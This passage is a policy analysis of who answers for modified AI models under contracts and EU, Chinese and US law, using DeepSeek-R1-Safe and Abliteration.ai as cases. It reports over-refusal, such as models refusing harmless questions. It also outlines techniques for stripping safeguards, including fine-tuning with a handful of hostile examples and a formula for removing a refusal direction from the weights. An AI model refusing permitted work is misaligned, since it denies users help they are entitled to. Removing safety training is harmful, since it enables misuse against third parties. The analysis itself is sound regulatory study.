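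Warranties tend to be weak. In eCampusOntario's *OCIP Research and Collaboration Agreement* (2023), a Canadian template, neither side promises any particular result, and the university's lead researcher decides how to carry out the project after consulting the company. That makes sense for research, because nobody can guarantee a discovery. But if the project produces a model for public use, neither partner has promised the other that it is safer than the original.

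Liability caps limit what the partners can claim from each other. DESCA, a model agreement for consortia in EU-funded research, usually limits each partner's liability to its share of the project's costs. If a university with a €300,000 share supplied bad training data that cost the company €2 million, it would owe at most €300,000, unless it had acted deliberately or with gross negligence. Like a licence disclaimer, the cap doesn't limit what an injured outsider can claim. DESCA makes each partner responsible for harm that its own work causes to third parties, but if one partner wrote the training examples and the other trained the model, it may be impossible to tell whose work caused a bad answer.

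### What a model release needs

Research contracts are good at dividing up a paper, a patent or a piece of know-how. A released model needs attention for as long as people use it, and a standard template may not cover the following:

- Who approves the release? Huawei and the university could have agreed in advance on a minimum score against disguised requests and named the person on each side who had to sign.
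- Who tests the model? Ideally it would be someone who didn't train it. The contract should also let either partner publish poor results over the other's objection, which a clause like the one in Agreement 5 would prevent.
- Whose name goes on it? The model's page should list every organisation involved. A quick search before choosing the name might also have saved users from having two models called DeepSeek-R1-Safe.
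- Who receives fault reports? An office with a permanent address is better than a researcher's e-mail, since researchers leave. A deadline for replying would help too.
- Who can withdraw the model? In practice it is whoever controls the account. If the university wanted to take R1-Safe down and Huawei didn't, the password might matter more than the contract.
- Who answers once the project ends? The grant runs out and the students graduate, but the weights stay online. The contract would need to reserve people and computing time for repairs.

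Even a contract that answered all of these questions wouldn't settle them for a regulator, and EU law has its own rule for consortia.

Huawei and Zhejiang University may have dealt with all of these points, but no agreement between them appears to be public, so outsiders can't tell. Outsiders also couldn't enforce such an agreement, since a private contract normally gives rights only to the parties. The partners could fix most of this without revealing anything commercially sensitive by copying the clauses on testing, fault reports and withdrawal into the model's README. Template writers could also help by adding a page on releasing models. This would be a small addition to the Lambert agreements, which have already gained clauses on bribery and data protection as those subjects became important.

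## When EU law makes the modifier the provider

A European regulator would want to know which company or institution, if either, is the "provider" of R1-Safe, regardless of how Huawei and Zhejiang University divided their duties in private. The EU's AI Act, in force since August 2024, puts its duties for models on the provider, meaning whoever develops a model, or has it developed, and places it on the EU market under its own name. The Act doesn't specify when someone who changes another company's model becomes the provider of the result.

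The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) set out when a modifier becomes the provider. The guidelines aren't binding, since only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the AI Act authoritatively. But the Commission, the EU's executive, bases its enforcement on them, so a modifier would be unwise to ignore them.

Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026), a law firm's bulletin, dates guidelines on general-purpose AI to 18 July 2026 and, further down, to 28 April 2026, as if the European Commission had issued a new set. The firm most likely got the year wrong, because the publication page for the Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) gives 18 July 2025, and the rules in the bulletin match the 2025 text.

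### What a provider has to do

The duties apply to general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks well. As a rough test, the Commission treats a model as general-purpose if it can generate text, speech, images or video and took more than 10²³ FLOP (arithmetic operations) to train. Training a model with a billion weights on a lot of data takes about that much, and R1 has 671 billion weights. A model that meets this test can still fall outside the rules if it does only one task, such as transcribing speech.

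Since 2 August 2025, the provider of a general-purpose model has had to:

- document how it trained and tested the model, and show this to regulators on request
- tell companies that build on the model what it can and can't do
- adopt a policy for complying with EU copyright law
- publish a summary of the training content
- appoint a representative in the EU, if it is based elsewhere.

None of these duties requires a provider to make a model refuse anything. The Act's safety duties apply to a smaller class, models with "systemic risk", which it presumes to include any model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP. Their providers must also notify the Commission within two weeks, attack their own models to find weaknesses, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and guard against theft. R1 probably isn't in this class, because its training took an estimated 3.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, about a third of the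 threshold, though the Commission can also designate a model on other grounds.

### The one-third rule

Under the guidelines, a modifier becomes a provider only if its work causes a "significant change in the model's generality, capabilities, or systemic risk". The European Commission uses compute as the indicator. If M is the training compute of the modification and T that of the original model, the change is presumably significant when

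M > T ÷ 3.

Sometimes the modifier can't be expected to know T because the original developer never disclosed it. If the modifier can't estimate T either, the threshold becomes a third of 10²⁵ FLOP when the original is a systemic-risk model, and a third of 10²³ FLOP when it isn't.

The Commission chose a fraction because training compute grows roughly with the number of weights times the amount of data. Training on the same 15,000 safety examples takes far more compute for a large model than for a small one, so a fixed compute threshold could treat two people differently for making the same modification.

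What counts as training compute depends on the original model. For an ordinary model, the modifier counts only the compute used directly to update the weights. For a systemic-risk model, it must also count the compute it used to generate private training data, including examples it discarded. Under that rule, the Santa Cruz group that cut 40,961 requests to 1,000 would have had to count the compute used to generate the answers it threw away. Safety tests and the training of a separate reward model don't count in either case.

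### The rule applied to R1-Safe

Huawei used 1,000 chips, but its training time isn't public. The rule can still show how long those chips would have had to run. Assume that each has a peak speed of 3.2 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second and that training gets 30 percent of that. Together they do

1,000 × 3.2 × 10¹⁴ × 0.3 = 9.6 × 10¹⁶ FLOP per second,

or about 8.3 × 10²¹ FLOP a day.

| What the modifier knows about the original | Line | Days for 1,000 chips to reach it |
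|---|---|---|
| Nothing, and it is an ordinary model | 3.3 × 10²² FLOP | 4 |
| It took about 3.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train | 1.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 137 |
| Nothing, but it is a systemic-risk model | 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 402 |

If Huawei had no way to know or estimate R1's training compute, it would have become a provider within the first week of training. With an estimate, it would have become one only after 137 days of continuous training, more than half the time between R1's release and Huawei's announcement. The compute threshold is 34 times higher in the second case only because Huawei knows more about DeepSeek's training. The chips, the examples and the change in refusals are the same in both.

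The higher line almost certainly applies, because R1's size is public, outsiders have estimated its compute, and the Commission accepts estimates within a 30 percent margin of error. Assuming a different training speed doesn't help much either. If training ran at 10 percent of the chips' peak speed, the two lines for an ordinary model would fall at 12 and 410 days. At 50 percent, they would fall at about 2 and 82 days.

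Safety training rarely comes near either line. A common rule of thumb is six FLOP for each active weight and each word, or piece of a word, in the training text. China Unicom retrained the full R1 on about 50,000 examples. If each had 2,000 words or pieces, one pass took

6 × 37 × 10⁹ × 50,000 × 2,000 ≈ 2.2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP,

about one fifteen-hundredth of the lowest line in the table. Huawei and the university also used reinforcement learning, which costs more because the model has to write many answers of its own. But their training would have had to be some 50,000 times larger than this to reach a third of R1's estimated compute.

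So Huawei and Zhejiang University are probably not providers of R1-Safe, even though they deliberately changed what it refuses. The fallback also means that when an original developer discloses little about its training, third parties who modify its model are more likely to become providers. Those who modify a well-documented model can do much more before becoming providers.

### Who answers for a change below the line

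A modifier that does become a provider is responsible only for its own change. It has to document the modification, and its copyright policy and training summary cover only the data it added. For R1-Safe, even these limited duties would lead to the disclosure of some information its repository omits, including where the safety examples came from. If the original is a systemic-risk model, the European Commission presumes that the modified one is too, and the modifier takes on the full set of safety duties.

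Below the threshold, it isn't clear who has obligations. *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025), an analysis by the law firm Orrick, takes the lack of a stated rule to mean that the original provider remains responsible, even for changes it had no part in. If so, DeepSeek would have to keep its documentation current for a model it may never have examined. Orrick suggests an exception if the modifier releases the model under its own name, but "DeepSeek-R1-Safe" carries DeepSeek's name, not Huawei's.

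The Commission's guidelines give DeepSeek a decent counter-argument. A provider must keep its documents up to date over the model's "lifecycle", which the guidelines define as including later development by the provider or on its behalf. Huawei was apparently not working on DeepSeek's behalf. If the argument holds, nobody has to document Huawei's change.

Orrick advises original providers to protect themselves with contracts that require modifiers to report their modifications, allow audits and repay any fines they cause. This can work when the modifier is a paying customer. DeepSeek released R1 to everyone under the MIT licence, which gives it none of these rights.

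The guidelines also don't settle whether the compute used in repeated changes should be added together. A company that fine-tunes a model every month, using a twentieth of the original compute each time, would pass a third in total within seven months. Orrick therefore recommends keeping a running total. The guidelines also leave open what happens when seven different modifiers each use that much compute to change the previous one's version.

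### Consortia, hosting sites and the EU market

When several organisations develop a model for a consortium, the European Commission usually treats the coordinator as the provider. The consortium itself can be the provider instead, and the Commission decides case by case. An organisation that has another develop a model for it and then releases that model is the provider.

Who counts as the provider of R1-Safe would depend on facts that aren't public. If Huawei engaged the university to do the work, Huawei would be the provider. If the two worked as partners, the Commission would look for a coordinator. The evidence on who that was is mixed, since Huawei announced the model but the account that submitted it appears to be the university's. Partners could avoid this uncertainty by naming the coordinator on the model's page.

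A hosting site such as Hugging Face, which hosts 2.9 million models, isn't the provider of models that others upload. If a modifier develops a general-purpose model and uploads it there, the modifier is the provider. The site doesn't have to write the model's documentation, though it may still have duties under its own rules or other laws.

The provider rules apply only to models on the EU market, wherever the provider is located. A model reaches the market when somebody first supplies it there as part of a commercial activity, even for free. This can happen through a download site, a cloud service, a chatbot or a phone app. A company that uses a model only internally can also fall under the rules, if that use is essential to a service for others or affects people's rights in the EU. A university that posts a model for other researchers could argue that it isn't engaged in commerce. Huawei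 would find that harder to argue, because it sells the servers that R1-Safe runs on.

The Commission's examples include a first upload to a public site "for direct download on the Union market". They don't make clear whether this covers a Chinese site, such as ModelScope, that Europeans can visit. The position is clearer when someone builds a product with the model. If a Berlin company put an outside developer's model into a chatbot and offered the chatbot in Germany, the model would be on the EU market, and the model's developer would be the provider even if it had supplied the model outside the EU.

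The developer can avoid being the provider by clearly excluding distribution and use in the EU, in which case the Berlin company becomes the provider. R1's MIT licence contains no such exclusion, so DeepSeek is probably still the provider in Europe. Because DeepSeek released R1 before 2 August 2025, it has until 2 August 2027 to comply.

### Exemptions for research and open models

The Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before release. A laboratory can therefore remove all of R1's refusals to study the effect without taking on a provider's duties, as long as it does not release the modified model.

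The boundary is less clear when outsiders try an unreleased model. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (Schnurr 2026), a paper for the think tank CERRE, whose members include Apple and Microsoft, points to public websites where people compare new models before launch and to "private previews" for selected customers. The Act's research exemption doesn't cover "testing in real-world conditions". The Act has a regulated route for such tests of high-risk systems, described below, but apparently none for general-purpose models. A modifier that lets a hundred volunteers try to trick its new model therefore can't be sure that the exemption still applies.

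A separate exemption covers open-source models without systemic risk. Their providers don't have to document the model for regulators or for companies that build on it, or appoint an EU representative, but they still need the copyright policy and the training summary. To qualify, the provider must release the model under a licence that lets anyone access, use, modify and redistribute it, and must publish the weights and information about the model's design, use and limitations. The European Commission rules out licences that forbid commercial use or require a separate agreement above a certain number of users. It also rules out models available only on the provider's own site if people must pay or see advertisements there.

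DeepSeek should qualify for the open-source exemption for R1 because the model has an MIT licence. If Huawei and the university were providers of R1-Safe, they might not qualify, because its README has no licence.

The exemption is also in tension with the safety terms that some developers write into their licences. The Commission defines a free licence as one that lets anyone alter the model without payment "or other restrictions". Licensors may add proportionate safety terms, but the guidelines describe these as limits on using the model in dangerous fields. A ban on removing safeguards, like Meta's, limits modification rather than use. A developer that required modifiers to keep its safety training could therefore lose the exemption and have to do more paperwork, though the Commission hasn't ruled on such a clause. Orrick advises developers to check any restriction carefully before relying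 on the exemption.

### The riskiest changes need little compute

The main objection to the one-third rule is that the compute used to modify a model has little to do with how dangerous the modification is. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) cites Qi and colleagues, who compromised a model's safety training with ten hostile examples for less than 20 cents, and the UK AI Security Institute, which found that a few dozen examples can remove safeguards within minutes. Changes like these fall below any plausible compute threshold, so the rule doesn't cover the modifications that matter most for safety.

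In its published answers to common questions, the European Commission says that modifiers become providers "only in exceptional circumstances", so that the vast majority of developers can build on existing models without excessive regulation. In its guidelines, the Commission acknowledges that few modifications currently meet the test, which it calls "primarily forward-looking" because modifiers may use more compute in future. It has also said that it may change its approach.

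Gomes is right about the gap, but lowering the threshold would not close it. If the Commission made everyone who fine-tunes a model a provider, a hospital that trained a model on its own records would have to publish a training summary, and so, in theory, would an anonymous uploader of a model with its refusals removed. Only the hospital would comply. Even if the uploader did too, they would have to document the removal but not reverse it, because the duties to reduce risk apply only to systemic-risk models.

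The Commission has some room to treat modifiers as providers even when they fall below its compute threshold. The test in its guidelines is whether the modification significantly changes the model, including its systemic risk, and the compute figure is only indicative. If someone stripped the safeguards from a model far above 10²⁵ FLOP, the Commission could argue that this significantly changed the model's systemic risk, however little compute it took. But that argument would conflict with the Commission's own published answers, which tie provider status "specifically" to the one-third figure.

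Safeguards can also be removed cheaply from models whose weights are not public. Qi and colleagues did this to an OpenAI model through the company's paid fine-tuning service, without having the weights. In such cases, the Commission may treat the original provider as the modifier, because control of the weights is an important factor. This is at least workable, since a company that runs a fine-tuning service can test the resulting models.

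In *The Open-Weight Paradox*, Gomes argues that restricting access to open models would push people towards channels that nobody monitors and hurt countries that can't train their own. Gomes proposes putting controls in the chips rather than setting a lower threshold. Special hardware would record training runs and limit the compute available to unrecorded ones, under an international body loosely modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency.

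This would help with large secret training runs, but it seems unlikely to catch a change that costs 20 cents. A limit high enough to exempt ordinary users would exempt that change too. Logging might catch it, but only if nearly every chip that can run a small model kept logs, including the millions already in use. Gomes acknowledges the difficulty of older hardware and lists liability for those who deploy modified models as one of several layers of protection.

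### Changes to finished systems

AI systems, meaning finished products with a model inside, fall under a different test from the one-third rule for models, and it has no compute threshold. The Act treats some systems as high-risk, such as those used to screen job applicants, to manage critical infrastructure or in some medical devices. The provider of a high-risk system must assess it against the Act's requirements before putting it on the market.

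A third party who makes a "substantial modification" to the system becomes its provider and must have it assessed again. A modification is substantial if it was not foreseen in the first assessment and either affects compliance with the requirements or changes the system's intended purpose. Schnurr wants the Commission to publish a list of the kinds of change that can raise risk, including fine-tuning on different data, further training on human feedback, replacing guardrails and adjusting safety thresholds. A third party could then become the provider by changing what a system refuses, even if the change took few resources.

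If an employer replaced R1 with R1-Safe in a recruitment tool, the tool might start to decline CVs that mention human rights campaigning. That could well affect its accuracy and fairness, which the Act regulates. Whether the swap was a substantial modification would then depend on how broadly the original provider had written its first assessment. Schnurr notes that providers can therefore choose how much reassessment others have to do later.

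Some changes affect several products without triggering the rule for any of them. In one of Schnurr's examples, a hospital uses one system to score patients' risk before surgery and another to suggest anaesthetic doses based partly on that score. The first system's supplier retrains it on data from newer patients, a change already covered in its assessment. Neither system has been substantially modified, but the second now receives scores unlike those its supplier tested it on.

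A company can also become the provider of a high-risk system by giving an existing system a new purpose, without altering it technically, for example by using a general chatbot to filter job applicants. Borderline cases are difficult because general chatbots have no initial assessment to compare the new use with. Schnurr asks, for instance, whether an employer becomes a provider when its HR staff use an ordinary assistant to summarise CVs but rank the candidates themselves.

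According to Mayer Brown, draft guidance from May 2026 would treat a provider as intending high-risk uses if it presents its system as broadly applicable and doesn't exclude them. A company selling a chatbot built on R1-Safe would therefore be wise to state in writing that the chatbot isn't for recruitment.

None of these high-risk duties applies yet. The EU has postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment and to 2 August 2028 for systems built into regulated products, as Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) reports.

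### The ban on sexual images

Since 2 December 2026, under the same package of amendments, the Act has also banned AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material, or sexual or intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. The ban covers video and audio too. According to Mayer Brown, it applies to putting a system on the EU market for this purpose, putting one on the market without reasonable safety measures to prevent such output, and using one to create it.

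The part about safety measures matters most to modifiers. Someone who removes the filters from an image model and offers the result as an app could break the law without intending anyone to make such pictures. It doesn't matter how much compute the modification used or whether the modifier counts as the provider of the underlying model. This comes much closer than the one-third rule to holding modifiers accountable for safety modifications.

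The ban covers systems, though, and a file of weights on a hosting site is only a model. Someone who uploads an altered image model with no interface might argue that the app's builder is the one breaking the law, but the operator of a website that undresses people in photographs on request could not. The ban is a few days old, so no regulator or court has had time to test this distinction.

### Enforcement since August 2026

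The Commission has been able to punish breaches of the model rules since 2 August 2026. Its AI Office can now demand information, examine a model, require changes, and restrict or withdraw a model from the market. It can fine a provider up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. An implementing act in force since 10 August sets out how providers must give the Commission access to a model and how they can respond to its preliminary findings (reproduced on the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* page).

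The AI Office fits Bovens's idea of a forum better than a hosting site or a licensor does, but it has these powers only over providers. It also prefers to start with technical talks with companies, which the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* calls the "first tool of choice".

The Commission sent its first formal requests for information in late August, no later than the 26th, when Borak (2026) reported them in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* incorrectly dates them to 29 August, probably because of a LinkedIn post by Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president for technology. She wrote it on the weekend of 29 and 30 August, according to Boursorama's *IA : après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des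 informations* (2026), and the Commission confirmed the requests on 1 September.

Mondaq describes two sets of requests. One asked developers about security, independent testing and monitoring after release. The other went to more than 30 companies that had neither published a summary of their training content nor joined the informal talks. The Commission hasn't published a list of recipients. By October it was reviewing the replies, and Arab 48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) reported that the recipients included Chinese companies and that the requests did not establish any breach. Nothing public indicates that the Commission asked any recipient about a model it had modified.

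Who supervises a modified model also depends on the product. The AI Office supervises general-purpose models, and systems whose provider also made the underlying model. National authorities supervise most other systems, so German authorities would normally supervise a Berlin company's chatbot built on R1-Safe. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) acknowledges that this supervision depends on member states giving their authorities enough resources.

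Outsiders can prompt the AI Office to act. Companies that build on a general-purpose model can complain about its provider through a dedicated channel, and people who work with providers can report violations through a secure whistleblower tool. The Berlin company could complain about DeepSeek, but probably not about Huawei, if Huawei isn't a provider. Similarly, a doctoral student who helped to modify a model and knows that its published test results are wrong may have no provider to report if the project stayed below the one-third threshold.

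## Rules on modifiers in China, the United States and Britain

Chinese regulators can mostly avoid deciding who counts as the maker of a modified model, because their main rule applies to whoever offers the service. The country's interim measures on generative AI took effect in August 2023 and cover anyone who offers AI-generated text, images, audio or video to the public in mainland China. The translation in AGORA's archive of AI laws, *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023), calls these parties "providers". They include individuals and companies that offer a model only through a programming interface, and they are closer to what EU law calls deployers.

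### What a Chinese service answers for

Article 9 of the interim measures makes the provider responsible as the producer of the content. If a Shanghai company ran a chatbot on R1-Safe and it wrote something illegal, the company would be responsible for the text, whether the fault came from DeepSeek's original training or from the examples that Huawei and Zhejiang University added.

The provider must uphold "core socialist values" and keep out content that incites subversion or separatism, harms the nation's image, promotes terrorism or spreads false information. When the provider finds illegal output, it must stop the output, report it to the authorities and correct the model through measures such as further training. A Chinese deployer can therefore have a legal reason to modify a model or find someone else to do it.

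The Library of Congress (2023) notes that an earlier draft would have required every provider to apply for a security assessment before opening a service to the public. The final text requires providers to complete the assessment and file their algorithms only if their services can influence public opinion or mobilise people. A general chatbot open to everyone almost certainly falls into that group.

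Article 19 also lets regulators require providers to explain their models, the sources of their training data, their rules for labelling it and how their algorithms work. If a provider breaks the rules, officials can warn it, order corrections or suspend the service. This fits Bovens's definition of accountability better than anything else that applies to R1-Safe, although it holds the chatbot's operator to account, not necessarily the people who retrained the model.

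The Shanghai company might find those questions hard to answer, because Huawei and the university haven't published their safety data or said who labelled it. The company would have to ask them privately, and could choose another model if they refused. A commercial customer can therefore get an explanation that the public can't, but only if the modifier wants its business.

### The pass marks, and why a filter may not be enough

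The numbers are in a national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, which the authorities issued in April 2025. It took effect on 1 November, about six weeks after Huawei announced R1-Safe. *Cybersecurity Technology* (2026), a translation by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, lists the organisations that drafted the standard. They include Zhejiang University, Huawei's cloud company, all four institutions behind RealSafe-R1, and DeepSeek, R1's original developer. The modifiers of R1 and its developer therefore helped to write the test for services built on their models.

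The standard lists 31 risks. Eight concern socialist values, nine discrimination, five commercial violations, seven other people's rights, and two the accuracy and usefulness of services in sensitive fields such as medicine. Its reference tests set three pass marks:

- At least 90 percent of sampled answers must contain none of the 31 risks. The sample has at least 1,000 questions.
- The model must refuse at least 95 percent of the questions on a list of those it should refuse.
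- It must refuse no more than 5 percent of the questions on a list of those it should answer.

The standard defines "model-generated content" as what the model produces directly, before any other processing, so on a plain reading the first test ignores filters. In DeepSeek's own tests, 74.8 percent of R1's answers were safe without the company's filter and 91.5 percent with it. If the official test gave similar results, a service using ordinary R1 would fail even with a good filter, and its operator would need a version with different weights, which a company such as Huawei could sell it.

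The evidence that R1 would fail is mixed, though. DeepSeek's questions left out politics, and China Unicom's tests, which follow a Chinese government standard, found that unmodified R1 models gave harmful answers less than 3 percent of the time. A modifier might still add restrictions for a margin of safety. A model whose true rate of acceptable answers was 89 percent would pass a single test of 1,000 questions about one time in six, and a model at 91 percent would fail about as often.

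The third pass mark limits how often a model can refuse questions it should answer. These questions must cover China's political system, beliefs, history and "heroic martyrs", as well as gender, age and health, so a model that refused every question about China would fail. The 32-billion-weight version of RealSafe-R1 refused 18.8 percent of harmless English prompts, and would probably fail if it refused these questions at the same rate.

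The check is weaker than it looks because, under the standard, assessors build the question lists and service providers organise the assessments in-house. An operator can fill the list of answerable questions with easy ones. For a borderline question on neither list, a refusal carries little risk for the operator, while a bad answer could lead to a suspension. Operators therefore have a strong reason to train models to be cautious in the area where Huawei's critics complain of censorship.

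The standard sets no pass mark for disguised requests, of which R1-Safe resisted only 40 percent. A model with the same weakness could therefore pass if most of its test questions were undisguised. Operators must, however, monitor user input for attacks.

AGORA's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services (Technical Documentation)* (2024) required any service built on a third party's foundation model to use one already filed with the authorities. This left unclear whether a retrained copy of a filed model qualified, since retraining changes the model. The 2025 standard drops the requirement. It asks operators to reassess safety after important model updates and to give users summary information about the models they use. Officials may still prefer filed models in practice, but the written requirements now apply to the finished service, regardless of who trained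 the underlying model.

GB/T marks a recommended standard, and CSET doubts how far the authorities can enforce the stricter parts of this one amid fierce competition. However, the standard states that it supports the filing process, so an operator that ignores it may struggle to launch its service.

### Research and bare weights

The interim measures exempt companies, universities and research institutes that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the mainland public. Zhejiang University could retrain R1 in its laboratory to strengthen or weaken the model's safeguards without having to explain the changes under these rules. A company that used R1-Safe only among its own staff would also be exempt.

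The measures regulate services that generate content and don't mention the release of weights. Someone who uploads a model to ModelScope gives the public a file, so the natural reading is that an upload alone falls outside the measures, though a regulator could argue that the public has received the means of generation. If the model is put on people's phones as part of a product, however, the standard requires the on-device service to include a safety module, update its keyword lists and push fixes when someone finds a weakness.

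Huawei and the university are therefore probably not accountable to anyone under the interim measures for releasing R1-Safe as a set of files. If Huawei offered the model to the Chinese public through its cloud, it would become a provider with all the duties above. If a deployer built its own chatbot on the files, the deployer would have those duties instead.

The same gap exists when someone removes a model's refusals. A service in Shanghai that ran such a model would fail the 95 percent test and could lose its right to operate, but the measures would not cover the person who removed the refusals and uploaded the weights. Other Chinese laws might apply to that person, especially if somebody used the model for a crime.

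### How three American states count compute

California, New York and Illinois have passed similar laws on the most powerful models. California's has applied since January 2026. New York's takes effect on 1 January 2027, as do the first duties under Illinois's law, which the governor signed in July 2026. All three define a "frontier model" as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, about thirty times the estimate for training R1.

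They do count the original model's compute when somebody fine-tunes it. AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) reproduces the rule, under which the total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification. If T is the original compute and M the modifier's, the result is a frontier model when

T + M > 10²⁶.

The duties, however, fall on a "frontier developer", and California defines that as someone who has trained a frontier model and who "has used, or intends to use" enough compute to meet the threshold. On the most natural reading, the modifier's own work has to satisfy

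M > 10²⁶.

If a start-up uses 10²⁰ FLOP to fine-tune an open model that took 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train, the result is a frontier model, but nobody has to document the change. The start-up isn't a frontier developer, and the original developer doesn't have to publish anything about the new version because the disclosure duty applies only to a developer that is itself releasing a model.

A lawyer could argue that the threshold already includes the original run, so the start-up inherits T. The words "the person has used" make that argument difficult in California, and in New York, where New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* has the same definition. According to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's summary, *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), the New York law also excludes companies that only use, host or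 build applications on other developers' models. That leaves out hosting sites and most deployers.

Illinois may be different, because the Senate-passed version of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* covers anyone who trains a frontier model "using computing power that meets the technical specifications" and omits the phrase about what the person has used. If the final law keeps that wording, the start-up has reason to worry, since the specifications count the original training run. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) treats the thresholds in the three states as materially identical, and a court might well agree, given how closely Illinois copied the others. But the firm's summary doesn't discuss fine-tuning by a third party.

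This point makes no practical difference for R1-Safe, because the 1,000 chips that Huawei used would need about 33 years to perform 10²⁶ operations at the speed assumed earlier for the EU's compute test.

Frontier developer status also depends on the company rather than the modification. A company that has trained its own frontier model would have to publish a transparency report if it substantially modified someone else's model by fine-tuning and released the result, but a start-up without its own frontier model could make the same change without publishing one. California's earlier bill, SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, explicitly addressed fine-tuned copies.

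### Revenue, universities and joint projects

Most of the heavier duties apply only to "large" frontier developers, whose annual revenue, including that of affiliates, exceeds $500 million. They must publish a safety framework and summarise their assessments of catastrophic risks, such as a single incident causing more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. In New York, and in the Illinois Senate's text, the main penalties also apply only to large developers. Both require small frontier developers to report serious incidents, but their provisions on fines for failing to report don't mention small developers.

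The $500 million revenue test applies only to frontier developers, so it doesn't matter until somebody crosses the compute threshold. Huawei earns far more than $500 million, and Zhejiang University isn't that kind of business, but neither fact matters below the threshold. The typical university-company partnership is left out because it uses too little compute, even though its revenue could be enormous and its modification could remove every safeguard in the model.

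New York exempts accredited colleges in the state to the extent that they are doing academic research. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* points out that California has no such exemption. Illinois's Senate text has none either, though sharing a model mainly for research doesn't count as deploying it. The New York exemption wouldn't cover Zhejiang University or the Santa Cruz group, which are outside the state, or a company working with an exempt college. New York defines a "person" to include joint ventures and groups acting in concert, so two partners couldn't avoid the law by each doing half of a very large training run.

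More derivatives will meet the definitions as training runs get larger. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* reports that only a few models exceed the threshold now, and that analysts expect about 30 to do so by 2027 and over 200 by 2030. If some of these have public weights, people will be able to make frontier models cheaply by altering them, without becoming frontier developers.

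California's legislators anticipated part of this. Their law includes a finding that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may one day pose catastrophic risks and need further legislation. It also requires the state's Department of Technology to recommend changes to the definitions by 1 January 2027 and each year after. Those changes could cover modifiers, but the department must also consider whether people can tell in advance if the law applies to them, which is hard for a modifier when the original developer hasn't disclosed T.

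The laws also make unauthorised modification of a frontier model's weights a reportable "critical safety incident" if it causes death or injury. Changing a model under a permissive licence like R1's is authorised, so it wouldn't count, but removing safeguards in breach of a licence like Meta's might. Even then, the original developer would have to report the incident, and it might not know what had happened. New York also preserves a large developer's right to argue that somebody else was responsible for the harm, and a modifier would be an obvious candidate.

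### Abliteration.ai

These rules are weakest for companies like Abliteration.ai, a start-up in Palo Alto, California. Since September 2026 it has sold access to a version of GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, with most of the model's refusals removed. According to Gizmodo's *While AI Industry Frets Over Safeguards, One Company Is Building a Model*, the company advertises AI that "doesn't say no" and recommends it for offensive cyber work that other models decline.

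The method, orthogonalisation, needs almost no training. In its usual form, the modifier runs the original model on some requests it refuses and some it accepts, and compares the numbers that the two groups produce inside the model. The average difference gives a direction, r, associated with refusal. The modifier then edits the relevant blocks of weights W so that they can no longer write anything in that direction:

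W′ = W − r rᵀ W,

where r has length 1. There is no fine-tuning, so M is close to zero. However much compute Z.ai used, Abliteration is nowhere near being a frontier developer in California, its home state, or in New York. In Illinois the looser wording might matter if GLM-5.3 took more than 10²⁶ FLOP and a court treated the edit as training, but each step is doubtful.

Federal rules require even less. Gizmodo reports that the Trump administration's pre-release safety check is voluntary and exempts open-source models, and that no other federal policy requires developers to include specific safeguards. The EU's one-third rule would not cover the company either.

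Abliteration is therefore restrained mostly by its own policy. A spokesperson told Gizmodo that its models won't write text depicting child sexual abuse or self-harm, and can't make images or video. SC Media's *Abliteration.ai launches service for uncensored AI models* describes a moderation layer that customers can switch on for their own users, and reports that the company had not yet introduced robust identity checks. Abliteration's co-founder, named only as Devon, argues that defenders need to imitate attackers to move quickly.

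Some of the demand is clearly legitimate. Gizmodo notes that many Anthropic customers complained when its Fable 5 model refused harmless questions about cybersecurity and biology. But without identity checks the company can't know whether a customer is testing its own network or somebody else's, which weakens the argument considerably. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations called it alarming that American firms can sell dangerous capabilities without any regulation.

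American law on frontier models treats Abliteration, which runs its model on its own service, the same as someone who publishes weights with the safeguards removed. Abliteration could still add checks or cut off a customer, but the uploader loses that control after the first download.

### Existing consumer protection powers

The New York law and the Illinois text both leave other legal duties in place. The most relevant is section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act, which bans unfair or deceptive commercial practices whatever the size of the company or model. States have similar laws.

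Deception requires a claim or omission that is likely to mislead reasonable customers about something important to them. It would be easy to bring a deception case against a modifier that sold an "uncrackable" model after its own tests showed otherwise. The rule could also cover a seller that advertised a high refusal rate for harmful requests but hid that its model refused most harmless ones too.

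A deception case against Abliteration would be weak, because the company tells customers what it removed. The FTC would more likely have to argue that the product is unfair, by showing that it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that the benefits don't outweigh. The injured people would usually be the customers' victims, not the customers themselves. The FTC has acted in such a case before, against sellers of phone-tracking apps that people used for stalking. But those apps had a narrow purpose, and Abliteration can point to security teams that use its model lawfully.

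The FTC's authority mainly covers for-profit businesses. In a joint project between a company and a university, it could question the company about a misleading safety claim but would usually have no authority over the university that produced the figures.

### Britain's rule on purpose

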